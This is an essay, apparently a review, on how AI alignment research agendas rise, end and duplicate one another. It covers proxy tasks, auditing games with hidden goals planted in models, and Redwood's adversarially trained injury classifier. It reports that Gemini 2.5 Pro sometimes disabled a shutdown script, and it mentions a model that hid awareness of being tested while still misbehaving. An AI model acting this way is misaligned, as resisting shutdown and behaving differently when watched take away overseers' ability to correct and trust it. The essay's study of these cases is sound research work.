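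A proxy task can also show that a problem does not need interpretability tools. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving mathematics problems. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model always complied. They could stop there because the task was to explain and change the behaviour, not to demonstrate a particular method.

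Critics object that people will learn to do well on a proxy without making progress towards the goal. This is Goodhart's law, and the DeepMind team acknowledges the danger. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases and miss every competent liar. The team recommends checking regularly for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and changing the proxy when it does. This is sensible, but it's hardest to do where it matters most, because researchers use a proxy when they can't observe the goal directly.

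One example is the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began when Jack Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind researchers that many steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not bring back the misbehaviour. A team that measured success by what the model mentioned could have stopped at the first of these directions and missed the problem. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for a final check but not for guiding research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

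Other researchers reject the goal of quick usefulness more fundamentally. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the attempt to fully understand how neural networks work. He argues that such understanding makes it much easier to find out what is really going on, and that the field is making progress by finding simpler circuits that describe a network's computation more faithfully. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular task.)

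From this point of view, short-term proxy tasks may be the wrong test. Suppose researchers need to understand 90% of a network before they can rule out hidden goals, and at 30% their methods still lose to a linear probe on every such task. A field that judged the methods by those tasks would abandon them at 30%, even if they were on course to reach 90%. But the field would see the same results if the methods were never going to get past 30%.

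DeepMind replies that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that research with regular feedback gets further for the same effort. The team therefore wants to judge ambitious work by its practical results too, although it can't rule out that more time and investment would make full understanding possible. The central question is whether partial understanding brings partial benefits, because years of failure on practical tasks are strong evidence against an approach if it does and weak evidence if it doesn't. Another comparison of SAEs with linear probes would not settle this, because both sides could accept the result and still disagree about what it implies.

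Judging ambitious work by its circuits has the same problem. We can measure how simple a circuit is and how accurately it reproduces a network's behaviour on chosen examples, but defenders of the work still need their own argument that such results lead to full understanding.

### Auditing games

One criterion both sides might accept is an *auditing game*, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. DeepMind's essay describes a version by Marks and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal. Other researchers then tried to discover the goal.

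The game has a known answer, which most attempts to understand a language model lack. It also tests whether researchers can find something important without being told to look for it, which is what many people want from interpretability. Researchers who use SAEs, read transcripts or try to reverse-engineer the whole network could all play, under rules the organisers agree on in advance. The DeepMind team has found SAEs useful for extracting a hidden goal, among other things, and is still interested in SAE research aimed at games like this.

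A convincing comparison would need many games. Suppose that seven of ten teams with SAEs find the goal, and four of ten teams without SAEs do. If SAEs made no difference and 11 of the 20 teams were going to succeed anyway, the SAE teams would do at least this well about 18% of the time by chance, so the result would settle little. Using AI agents as investigators, which the DeepMind team also suggests, could provide more games, but a method that helps an agent might not help a person.

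The bigger difficulty is again whether the measure tracks what researchers want to achieve. A goal that researchers plant in a few days of fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than one that develops by itself during training. Teams that play often might also learn to recognise signs of the planting method, which would raise their scores without helping them find a real hidden goal. The DeepMind team holds research on such altered models to a higher standard, because the models' quirks may not generalise. Its other suggestion is to extract dangerous knowledge from a real model that has learned to refuse requests for it. This relies less on an artificial flaw but tests a narrower skill.

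Auditing games also need the kind of control that SAE measures long lacked. Some models should have no planted goal, and the teams should not know which ones. Otherwise, a team that always reports a hidden goal and guesses a popular one could do well without understanding anything about the model.

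## Do waves end in published negative results or in silence?

Unlike auditing games, most research agendas do not end with a clear result. People stop working on them, and what others learn depends on what those people write down before they leave.

An agenda can end in four ways:

- In a *published negative result*, researchers report that a method failed, or did no better than a simpler one, and show their evidence.
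- In a *stated change of priorities*, they announce that they are leaving and say why, as Anthropic's interpretability team did in 2026.
- In *absorption*, the work continues under another name or inside a larger agenda.
- In *silent fading*, the work stops without a published explanation.

These endings can overlap. Google DeepMind's 2025 post on SAEs reported negative results and announced a change of priorities. A negative result doesn't always end an agenda, though. Work on debate continued after Barnes and Christiano reported the obfuscated-arguments problem.

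How a wave ended matters to a newcomer who finds a promising idea from 2021 that nobody seems to be working on. If someone published a negative result, she can check whether the experiments were sound. If another agenda absorbed the idea, she only needs its new name to find the later work. If work on it stopped without explanation, she can't tell whether the idea failed, the money ran out, or its only researcher took another job.

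### The Shallow review and its graveyard

The most systematic record of how waves end is an annual survey by a small research consultancy. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), said the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". Its lead author wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. The survey included any agenda that the reviewers knew of and that at least one person had recently worked on. The reviewers warned that it probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

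*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started from the previous year's list, and the reviewers spent about an hour on each entry. They put agendas with no public output that year on a separate list, and agendas they knew to be inactive on another, called the Graveyard.

The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), was more thorough. According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected about 3,300 candidate links from the work of about 120 researchers, posts on the main online forums, other people's reading lists, and papers that mention AI alignment, AI safety or steerability in the title or abstract. A language model first filtered the links cautiously, and the team then sorted the remaining ones by hand into about 70 agendas. For most agendas that seemed inactive or had no output, the team asked people involved whether it had missed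 anything. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise.

The 2025 list of agendas and organisations without public output includes Conjecture's Cognitive Software, Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs. Arb Research describes them as otherwise active. The Graveyard includes the "science of evals", which studies how far tests of AI systems can be trusted, and about half of FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. The FAIR entry covers JEPA, a design for models that predict abstract features of their input instead of every detail.

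An idea's presence on either list is weak evidence of whether it works. Coordinal, which was building tools to automate alignment research, shut down in 2026. Its agents had done well on a research engineering benchmark, but its app was hard to use, its founder was burned out, and a funder declined to pay for the next stage. Its closure is therefore weak evidence against automated alignment research.

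The 2023 edition's Graveyard shows that it can be hard to tell whether an agenda has ended. Two entries, ambitious value learning and Redwood Research's interpretability work, have question marks. Several others list a successor. Iterated amplification, a plan to build a trustworthy overseer by repeatedly combining people with AI assistants, had become work on AI-written critiques and recursive reward modelling. Research on limiting an AI's side effects had become work on "power aversion".

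Debate was in that Graveyard too, with a note that it now went by other names. In 2025 it had its own entry again, with six outputs. Anyone who had counted debate, one of the best-known ideas in the field, as a dead agenda in 2023 would have been wrong.

### Ten agendas, two years later

The table covers ten agendas that the 2023 edition described as live. The outputs are the papers and posts Arb Research listed for the year to 30 November 2025.

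| Agenda in 2023 | Position in the 2025 edition | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment | No named successor at OpenAI, but weak-to-strong generalisation is an agenda with 4 outputs | Absorbed |
| Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight | Chain-of-thought monitoring, 17 outputs | Absorbed |
| Shard theory | Not an active agenda, but activation engineering has 15 outputs | Absorbed |
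| Boundaries between agents | Not an active agenda, but two of its researchers appear under "Aligning what?" | Absorbed |
| The sharp left turn | Not an active agenda | Published post-mortem, already noted in 2023 |
| Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation | Cognitive Software, no public output | Possibly silent |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) | Not an active agenda | Possibly silent |
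| Complete reverse engineering of networks | 33 outputs | Still active, though some teams left for stated reasons |
| Redwood's control research | 22 outputs | Still active |
| Developmental interpretability | 14 outputs | Still active |

Absorption was the most common ending, but the absorbed waves had very different histories. Externalised reasoning oversight meant getting a model to think in readable language and then checking its reasoning. By 2025, the idea had spread beyond the team that started it, and several companies were using it under the name chain-of-thought monitoring.

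Superalignment was OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, for which the company promised a fifth of its secured computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left, though the automated researcher had not failed a test. The company said it was integrating the work into its other research. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Part of the technical work continued, including weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

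Shard theory tried to explain an agent's behaviour as the product of many competing influences learned in training. The 2023 edition of the shallow review already credited its researchers mainly with experiments on steering, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed only its "descendents". The experimental tools survived, but the fate of the theory is much less clear. When later work absorbs an agenda, a negative result can stay hidden because nobody has to say which parts of the old agenda they no longer believe.

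The two possible cases of silent fading are uncertain. Conjecture wanted to build systems that imitate human reasoning closely enough to remain understandable, and may have continued this work in private under the new name. QACI, a plan to give an AI a goal defined entirely in mathematics, was still on the 2024 list but not among the active agendas a year later. Its absence from a survey does not prove that work stopped.

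Of the seven agendas that ended or changed form, only one had a post-mortem in the survey, and two may have faded silently. If these seven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of silent endings would be about 4% to 71%. They are not random, because they had to be recognisable in both editions. That excludes ideas too small or short-lived to get an entry, which are probably the most likely to disappear without an account.

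The classification adds further error because the reviewers reorganised their categories between editions, so an agenda can lose its heading while its researchers continue the same work. The *Methodology* page warns that omission of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence about relevance. The team also searched much harder in 2025, so the output counts can't show growth since 2023. The table is good evidence that all these endings occur, and that absorption is common enough to make a simple count of "dead" agendas misleading, but it can't show how often each ending occurs.

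### Redwood's injury filter

One of the frankest published accounts of a wave's end came from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. In 2021 it set out to build a system that would continue a story without ever describing an injury. These harmless fictional injuries stood in for a catastrophe that an AI must avoid every time.

One language model continued snippets of fan fiction. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each continuation was to describe an injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a strict threshold. The team then used *adversarial training*, retraining the classifier on descriptions of injuries that contractors had found it would let through. A tool helped the contractors by suggesting which words to change.

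Ziegler, Nix and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) that the classifier's strict threshold had cut the share of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to about 0.003% before any adversarial training. Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. The time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

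These improvements are real but far from "never". A rate of 0.003% still means about 30 injurious continuations per million. A contractor with the tool could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37. The reduction to 0.003% came from the threshold, so it was not evidence for adversarial training.

Redwood announced the project's results in an optimistic post in May 2022. Four months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team wrote that it had fallen well short of its target. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly chosen prompts, and some very obvious failures remained. The team also wrote, in a note added to the first post, that the post's tone had been too positive for such weak results.

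Redwood nevertheless declined to call this a negative result. The team thought that poor choices in its own training process might explain the outcome, so the experiment could not rule out adversarial training as a way to reach very high reliability. This was an honest reading of the evidence, but it meant that one of the field's most candid accounts of a failure left the main question open.

The account was still useful. Redwood had stated its goal in advance, so readers could see that it fell short. They could also see how the attempt worked and design a better one.

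### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a clear assessment of its own work but almost none of the evidence behind it. In 2017 it began new lines of research, which Nate Soares described in general terms in 2018. One was a search for new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to understand and align than those trained by today's methods. MIRI decided to keep the results private by default, partly because they might help others build more powerful AI without making it safer.

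In December 2020, MIRI reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that progress had been slower than it had hoped. It considered the effort largely a failure, in the sense that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, and they did not yet know what would replace it. MIRI's public research on the theory of agents continued separately.

MIRI admitted more than many organisations would have, and the admission was useful to donors and potential recruits. But another researcher could not use it to decide whether to look for new foundations for AI, because she would not know which approaches MIRI had tried, how far each had got, or what had gone wrong. Her only evidence would be that capable people had tried for about three years and become pessimistic.

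Secrecy may have been the right decision if the results really were dangerous. But outsiders could not examine the reasons for the failure, so it could not settle anything for them.

### Market-making

In 2020, Evan Hubinger proposed a method related to debate called *AI Safety via Market Making*. One model predicts what a person will believe about a question once she has heard all the arguments. A second model finds the argument that will change this prediction the most and shows it to her. This repeats until no new argument changes the prediction, as a market price settles when traders have no more news.

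Suppose the question is whether a program is safe to run. The first model predicts that the person will end up 70% confident that it is. The second model points out a bug, and the prediction falls to 20%. The second model then shows that no user can trigger the bug, and the prediction rises to 65%. If nothing else changes the prediction, 65% is the answer. Hubinger hoped that a misleading argument would have no lasting effect, because the second model would gain by exposing it.

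By November 2023, market-making was in the Shallow review's Graveyard. The entry gives only the idea's name and Hubinger's, with no reason for its end and no successor, although nearby entries name successors. Two years later, market-making was not an active agenda, though debate was. Hubinger had moved to Anthropic, where Arb Research lists him as the head of a team that stress-tests alignment methods.

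This is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that the agenda faded without a formal account. He or somebody else may have explained the reasons in a talk or a comment thread. Even so, a newcomer who consulted the field's main index of abandoned ideas would learn that people had abandoned this one, but not whether anyone had found a flaw in it.

### Why failures go unreported

Researchers get little reward for negative results. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024), Karl and colleagues argued that the field judges papers on new methods mainly by how well the methods perform on selected problems, which they said gives researchers the wrong incentives and makes the community less efficient. They called for publishing more negative results and proposed measures to make this normal. Their argument is about incentives, and they did not measure how many results are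 missing. But if 20 teams test a useless method and each has a 5% chance of succeeding by fluke, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If only successes are published, readers will see none of the failures.

A convincing negative result also takes more work than a positive one. One working version is enough to show that a method can work, but a team that wants to show it can't has to rule out the possibility that it built the wrong version. With three important design choices and three options for each, the team would have to test 27 versions, and a critic could still suggest a fourth option. Redwood's team stopped before finding out whether adversarial training or its own attempt was at fault. It could have spent another year on that question, but by then it had other projects that looked more promising.

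Staff changes also keep negative results from being published, because the people who leave are often the only ones who know which experiments failed and why, and their new employer has no reason to pay them to write it up. A large team can lose this knowledge when its members scatter, and a single departure is enough if an agenda has only one researcher.

Social pressure may also keep researchers quiet about failures. The essay *What just happened?* urges people to demand "honest public conversations about what happened" in alignment research, and to consider researchers' willingness to have them when deciding whom to fund or work for. It suggests that researchers are less open to alternatives because they want to stay in existing networks of power and money. This is one critic's view, and Redwood and MIRI are at least partial counterexamples. But in a small field where researchers may depend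 on the same few funders, admitting failure could hurt their prospects, especially if they are less established than Redwood and MIRI were.

A research wave changes some of these incentives. When a hundred people use a method, a researcher who publishes evidence that it doesn't work can expect readers and citations. That probably helps explain why critics of SAEs published large, careful comparisons while market-making got a line in an index. But this applies mainly to verdicts on the method as a whole. Someone who spent three months failing to apply an SAE to a particular task still has little reason to write about it.

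Work doesn't necessarily stop after a prominent verdict, either. The 2025 edition lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the agenda that includes SAEs, for the year DeepMind announced its change of priorities. Only the entry on attacking models to find their weaknesses lists more.

### What happens when journals accept the plan first

Psychologists have tested *registered reports* as a remedy for unpublished negative results. Researchers submit their question and methods to a journal before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

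*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. In 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports, the data supported the first hypothesis tested.

A simple formula makes the 96% hard to believe. Let *t* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and *w* the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm,

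share of positive results = t × w + 0.05 × (1 − t)

If half of all hypotheses are true and studies detect 80% of real effects, 42.5% of results should be positive, which is close to the figure for registered reports. To reach 96% without selective reporting, studies would have to detect at least 96% of real effects, even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true.

The two groups of papers differed in other ways. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which researchers may do when they doubt the original finding. But even among the registered reports that tested new ideas, only 50% of the results were positive, so replications can't explain most of the gap. Researchers might also choose the format for riskier hypotheses. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the format, though selective reporting remains the most plausible explanation for much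 of the difference.

The figures can't be transferred to alignment. Many alignment papers introduce a tool or describe a model's behaviour without testing a hypothesis, and nobody has made a comparable measurement of the field. A formal registered report could also be too slow for a wave, because several months of review might outlast interest in the method. The idea would still work in a quicker form. Before its main experiment, a team could publish a page describing what it will test and what would count as failure.

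### Do informal posts fill the gap?

Alignment researchers can publish failures quickly because much of their work appears on forums and company blogs, where posts need no editor's approval and can report half-finished work. Redwood corrected its optimistic account within four months, and DeepMind could publish its disappointing SAE results without turning them into a conference paper. The two organizations might never have submitted either text to a journal.

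Posts do less to solve the problem of selection, because researchers still decide whether to write one, and even a short post takes time from the next project. A short post also gives readers less reason to trust the result. Redwood's first post was informal too, and no outside reviewer had to approve its tone before thousands of people could read it. Commenters can do some of a reviewer's work, but only if someone with the right knowledge reads the post and has time to reply. Arb Research's team looked specifically for criticism of each agenda and found technical critiques "somewhat rare", though it thought it had probably missed many.

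The Shallow review is a good test of informal checking. A commenter from AE Studio, which has an entry in the 2025 edition, pointed out that the three papers listed under its name had titles that did not exist, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique that seemed to be entirely invented, with a placeholder for a web address. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible. The mistakes had survived a round of expert feedback on the draft. The commenter caught them quickly after publication, but he had a direct interest in the entry. Nobody has that interest in an abandoned agenda, so errors in accounts of why it ended are likely to last longer.

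Posts therefore give researchers a good place to publish negative results but little incentive to write them up. Registered reports work because researchers know before they start that a failure will count as a publication. Funders could offer something similar by holding back a small part of each grant until the researchers publish a short account of what they tried, whatever the outcome. This might have produced a page on market-making, though it would not have made MIRI's results safe to release.

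## How much work in a wave is duplicated, and can it be measured?

When researchers don't write up what they tried, other people may try it again, and successes get repeated too. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that this is normal in science, and hypothesized that every discovery is in principle a "multiple", which someone else would have made if the first discoverer had not. One of his examples, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. If Merton was right, a research wave should produce a lot of duplicates, because it puts many people to work on the same idea at once.

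Complaints about duplicated research date back to at least 1828, when followers of the social theorist Saint-Simon wrote that scientists risked repeating each other's experiments because nobody kept an inventory of discoveries. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, thought such complaints were often mistaken, because people looking back at a solved problem see who solved it but usually don't know how many others tried and failed.

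Suppose five teams work independently on a problem and each has a 30% chance of solving it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with 30% if the field had funded only one team. The chance that two or more succeed is 47%, so almost half the time a critic could object that the field paid for the same discovery more than once, even though funding the extra teams made a solution much more likely.

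Merton proposed that there is an optimum amount of redundancy, beyond which another team barely raises the chance of success. In the example, the second team adds 21 percentage points and the sixth adds 5. He accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems, which are bound to be solved once a scientist works on them seriously. On harder problems, he thought a second discovery also makes other scientists more likely to notice the result and helps confirm that it is true.

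### When a duplicate is also a replication

That last benefit depends on how the second group worked. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a study supports it 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. One supporting study raises the probability to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. But if the second group used the same data, model and code, the reader should stay at 80%, and the second study was a waste of effort.

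The same two papers can therefore be wasteful duplication or useful replication, and their abstracts may look alike either way. The second paper's value also depends on how uncertain the first result was. A reader already 99% sure would move only to 99.7% after another independent study.

Measuring waste requires estimating both how often groups unknowingly do substantially the same work and how often the second result adds confidence. The four methods below mostly address the first.

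### Authors' statements and similar abstracts

Duplicates are easiest to find when authors report them. In many papers, the authors mention that they recently learned of similar work, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026 about another team's experiment on debate training. Someone could count these mentions by searching a collection of papers for phrases like "concurrent work".

This misses authors who never heard of the other group or would rather not mention it. It can also overcount, because a polite author may describe any recent paper on the same topic as concurrent.

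A second method compares abstracts from the same period. In *The survival of scientific stylization*, Shu and Pan (2023) used a neural network to measure the distance between each of about 58 million papers and the five most similar papers in its field and year. The average distance fell from 0.613 in the 1960s to 0.427 in the 2010s.

Papers have become more alike by this measure, but that doesn't show that researchers duplicate more work. If a field publishes ten times as many papers, each paper will tend to have closer neighbours even if no two do the same work. A paper and its refutation can also have very similar abstracts, since they are about the same claim and often the same model. Duplicated work may also go undetected when two groups describe it in different terms.

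### Papers that later work uses in the same way

If two papers report the same discovery, later researchers tend to cite them in the same contexts. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used this to search 332,518 physics papers for such pairs. They trained a model on chains of citations to give each paper a list of numbers representing how later work used it, then looked for papers from the same year whose lists were closest.

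The method detected famous simultaneous discoveries, such as that of the J/ψ particle, which two teams announced on the same day in 1974. It also produced 18,417 candidate pairs, too many to check by hand, so Kim and colleagues examined only the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 64 were part of a simultaneous discovery, but in 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread their findings over several papers. The other 34, or 43% of the papers checked, reported discoveries that a different group had made independently.

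The candidate pairs include about 11% of all the papers. Multiplying the two percentages would give 5%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the share of physics papers that are independent duplicates, because 80 highly cited papers are a poor guide to the other 36,000 or so. The check also relied on authors' own statements, since Kim and colleagues counted a discovery as independent when the paper acknowledged its twin. This method therefore has some of the same weaknesses as the first one. It also can't find duplicates that nobody cites, and it is less useful for a wave that has only just ended because citations take time to accumulate.

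### Projects registered before publication

The best evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers record projects before publishing them. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to upload each structure to a database called the Protein Data Bank. They usually do this at about the time they submit a paper. The structure then stays hidden until publication, typically for two to six months. If no paper appears, it becomes public after a year.

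*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these dates to find races. Two teams count as racing if they worked on the same or a very similar protein and the losing team uploaded its structure before the winner's became public. The loser must therefore have finished without seeing the winner's structure. Among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, the paper found 1,611 races involving 3,279 projects, or about 5% of the total. Even if every losing project were a complete waste, only 2–3% of all projects would have been wasted.

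Some duplicated work was clearly not wasted. In one race, teams in Irvine and Leiden both determined how an enzyme called P450cam binds to a partner protein. The Leiden team collected its data seven months before the Irvine team but uploaded its structure a week after it, and the Irvine paper came out first, in *Science*. The Irvine team had chemically linked the two proteins, while the Leiden team combined crystallography with nuclear magnetic resonance. The Leiden team reported that the two structures were essentially identical. Its paper was therefore also a replication, which makes it less likely that either result was an artefact of the method.

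Biologists overestimated how much they would lose if a competitor published first. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them what they would expect in that case and compared the answers with records in the database.

| | Biologists' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped project still gets published | 67% | 85% |
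| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

If the scooped paper gets 21% fewer citations than the winner, it gets 44% of the pair's total (0.79/1.79). Reputation affected the split. A well-known lab that beat a little-known one got 65% of the citations, while a little-known lab that beat a well-known one got 46%. Scientists who lost a race also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34% fewer.

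These figures weaken Strevens's argument that the pursuit of credit spreads researchers across topics, because it assumes that losers get none. If losers get nearly half the credit, more people will stay on a crowded topic than he suggests.

The 5% includes only races in which both teams had practically finished. For example, if a project takes 20 months from data collection to upload and the structure then stays hidden for four months, a second team can start at any time in those 24 months without seeing the first team's result. But it counts as racing only if it starts in the first four months, because otherwise it uploads after the first team's structure is released. If starting times are spread evenly, one in six of the overlapping projects counts as a race.

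Hill and Stein also found that teams scooped after their first experiments but before they uploaded anything took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams scooped later. They tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does, and some used the winner's structure to help solve their own. Part of their early work was duplicated, but the final paper was different, so a count of similar papers would miss the overlap.

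### Two sparse autoencoder papers, weeks apart

The two papers that started the sparse autoencoder (SAE) wave show how hard it can be to classify a pair. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., September 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 4 October 2023) both reported that an SAE could split a language model's activations into interpretable parts.

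| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5, from several small organisations | 24, from Anthropic |
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A transformer with one layer |
| Part of the model | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 numbers per token | A layer of 512 neurons |
| Size of dictionary | Two latents per number in the main interpretability test | More than 4,000 latents, about eight per neuron |
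| Main comparison | Other ways of finding directions | Individual neurons |

The residual stream is the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Neurons are individual units inside a layer. So the two groups applied the same kind of tool to different parts of different models.

Cunningham and colleagues scored interpretability by how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from its description. The latents' advantage over directions from standard statistical methods shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Individual scores varied widely. The first five latents in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The team also edited latents to change which name the model predicted in sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", and needed to edit fewer latents than principal components.

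*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the second paper, gave evidence that latents are better units of analysis than individual neurons, according to Anthropic's summary. It did more than repeat Cunningham's work, because a bug in Cunningham's code or a peculiarity of the Pythia models would not have affected Anthropic's result. Readers therefore had good reason to be more confident that SAEs find interpretable directions in small language models. The paper also extended the claim to neurons and to a larger dictionary relative to the layer.

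The two groups' work was a useful replication of the finding, but close to a duplicate as evidence of SAEs' long-term promise. Both groups treated interpretable latents as the sign of success, and later audits found that SAEs with many random parts could score nearly as well on interpretability. If that measure was misleading, it could have misled both groups, so their agreement is only weak evidence that latents are the model's own concepts.

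It is also unclear whether the groups knew of each other. Anthropic's team could hardly have started and finished such a project in the few weeks between the papers, so the work almost certainly overlapped in time. But the general direction was already public. When Anthropic had published only results on toy models, credwood discussed its experiments in a blog post, *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*. The blogger was trying a similar method on a GPT-style model, using code adapted from a 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite as a similar approach.

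So at least three groups were pursuing much the same idea, and the work of one appears only on a blog. The titles of the two famous papers share only the words "language" and "models", so a search for similar titles would probably have missed the pair. A citation search would have found the pair easily, since later papers such as Kantamneni's cite the two together.

The case also suggests how duplication happens. A reader commenting on the forum version of the first paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, noted that most citations in its introduction were to other safety teams. One author replied that he had searched the literature, "though maybe not enough", and had concentrated on sparse coding and ways of decomposing a model's activations. Such a search can find similar methods but miss work that approached the same problem differently.

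### How to count duplicates in alignment

The figures from protein research and physics don't carry over to alignment. Hill and Stein chose proteins partly because each structure has one right answer, whereas two alignment teams can ask the same question and mean different things by it. Alignment researchers also don't have to register a project before they publish, so a study of duplication would have to start with finished work.

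The roughly 3,300 candidate links that Arb Research collected for its 2025 survey are a good starting point for measuring duplication, because they include forum posts as well as papers. The first step would be to follow every link, keep those that report a technical result, and record when each first became public. Suppose this leaves 1,400 items, spread evenly over 70 agendas and one year. They form about 979,000 possible pairs, but only 13,300 are within the same agenda. In about 5,750 of those, the two items appeared within 90 days of each other.

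Next, a language model would turn each abstract or opening paragraph into a list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. To avoid an arbitrary similarity threshold, the researchers could collect pairs whose authors call the work concurrent and set the threshold low enough to catch nine out of ten of them. Suppose 450 pairs pass this threshold.

Two alignment researchers would then read each pair separately, without seeing its score, and answer three questions:

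- Do both items ask the same question and use substantially the same method?
- Is there any sign that one group knew about the other's work, such as a citation, an acknowledgement or a shared author?
- Did the second group use a different model, dataset or implementation?

The second question is needed because 90 days is long enough for a deliberate follow-up, such as Nanda's weekend project. The third helps separate replication from waste.

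The main source of error would be duplicates below the threshold, which the readers would never see. To estimate how many there are, they should also read a random sample of the rejected pairs. Suppose they find 60 duplicates among the 450 pairs above the threshold, and 3 in a sample of 300 from the 5,300 below it. The best estimate is then

60 + (3/300) × 5,300 = 113

But three is a very small number to extrapolate from. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 70 to 210, so a precise estimate would need a larger sample of rejected pairs. If two people each read 750 pairs at 15 minutes per pair, they would need 375 hours in all, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. The study would still miss duplicates that Arb Research had filed under different agendas.

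Even if readers identified duplicate papers perfectly, their count would be a lower bound on duplicated work, because a group that sees its idea in someone else's paper may drop the project without publishing. If half of the scooped groups give up, there are as many abandoned duplicates as published ones. Researchers can find some abandoned projects in the Protein Data Bank, but only those that got as far as an upload.

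A survey could help fill this gap if it asked researchers which projects they dropped in the past year because somebody else published first. Asking how often they expect to be scooped would be much less useful, since the biologists' guess was nine times too high. It would be more reliable for funders to collect a dated page about each project when it starts and keep it private for a year. Someone could then compare the pages and count overlapping projects, whether or not they led to a paper.

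## Do waves draw effort away from neglected agendas?

Waves can waste effort on duplicated work. They could also crowd out less popular agendas by taking people, money or attention those agendas would otherwise have had. This harms the field only if some people in the wave would otherwise have worked on something neglected, and their work there would have been worth more. A large share of researchers working on one topic doesn't establish either condition.

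Suppose a wave has 100 people. Without it, 50 would never have joined the field, 40 would have worked on other popular topics, and 10 would have worked on neglected agendas. Count a year of work on any popular topic as 1 unit and a year on a neglected agenda as *x* units. The wave then changes the field's yearly output by

50 × 1 + 40 × (1 − 1) + 10 × (1 − x) = 60 − 10x

The neglected agendas lose ten people whatever *x* is, but the field as a whole loses only if *x* is above 6. If the 50 newcomers would have joined anyway and worked on other popular topics, the change is 10 × (1 − *x*), and the field loses as soon as *x* is above 1. The result therefore depends heavily on how many people a wave recruits from outside the field. Because *x* measures what ten more people would achieve, it can be low even for a very important problem if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

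### How big are the popular and the small agendas?

There were about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, according to counts of staff at organisations known for such work. These counts miss many academics and anyone who doesn't call their work AI safety. For example, the 2025 count lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a staff member there put the number at 18.

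*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that the equivalent of 10–50 full-time researchers worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A year later, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* put the figure at 50–100, although Google DeepMind's team had lowered its priority for SAEs that March. If the field had about 500 technical researchers in 2024, which fits its growth of roughly 21% a year, the share working on SAEs was 2–10% in 2024 and 8–17% in 2025. Given these wide ranges, the share could have grown several-fold or fallen slightly.

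The table compares SAEs with four smaller agendas. Control means getting useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms in a model during training. The learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. Brain-like AGI safety studies how brain circuits produce social instincts, in the hope of adapting some of them for AI.

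| Agenda | Estimated staff, 2024 | Outputs listed, 2024 | Outputs listed, 2025 |
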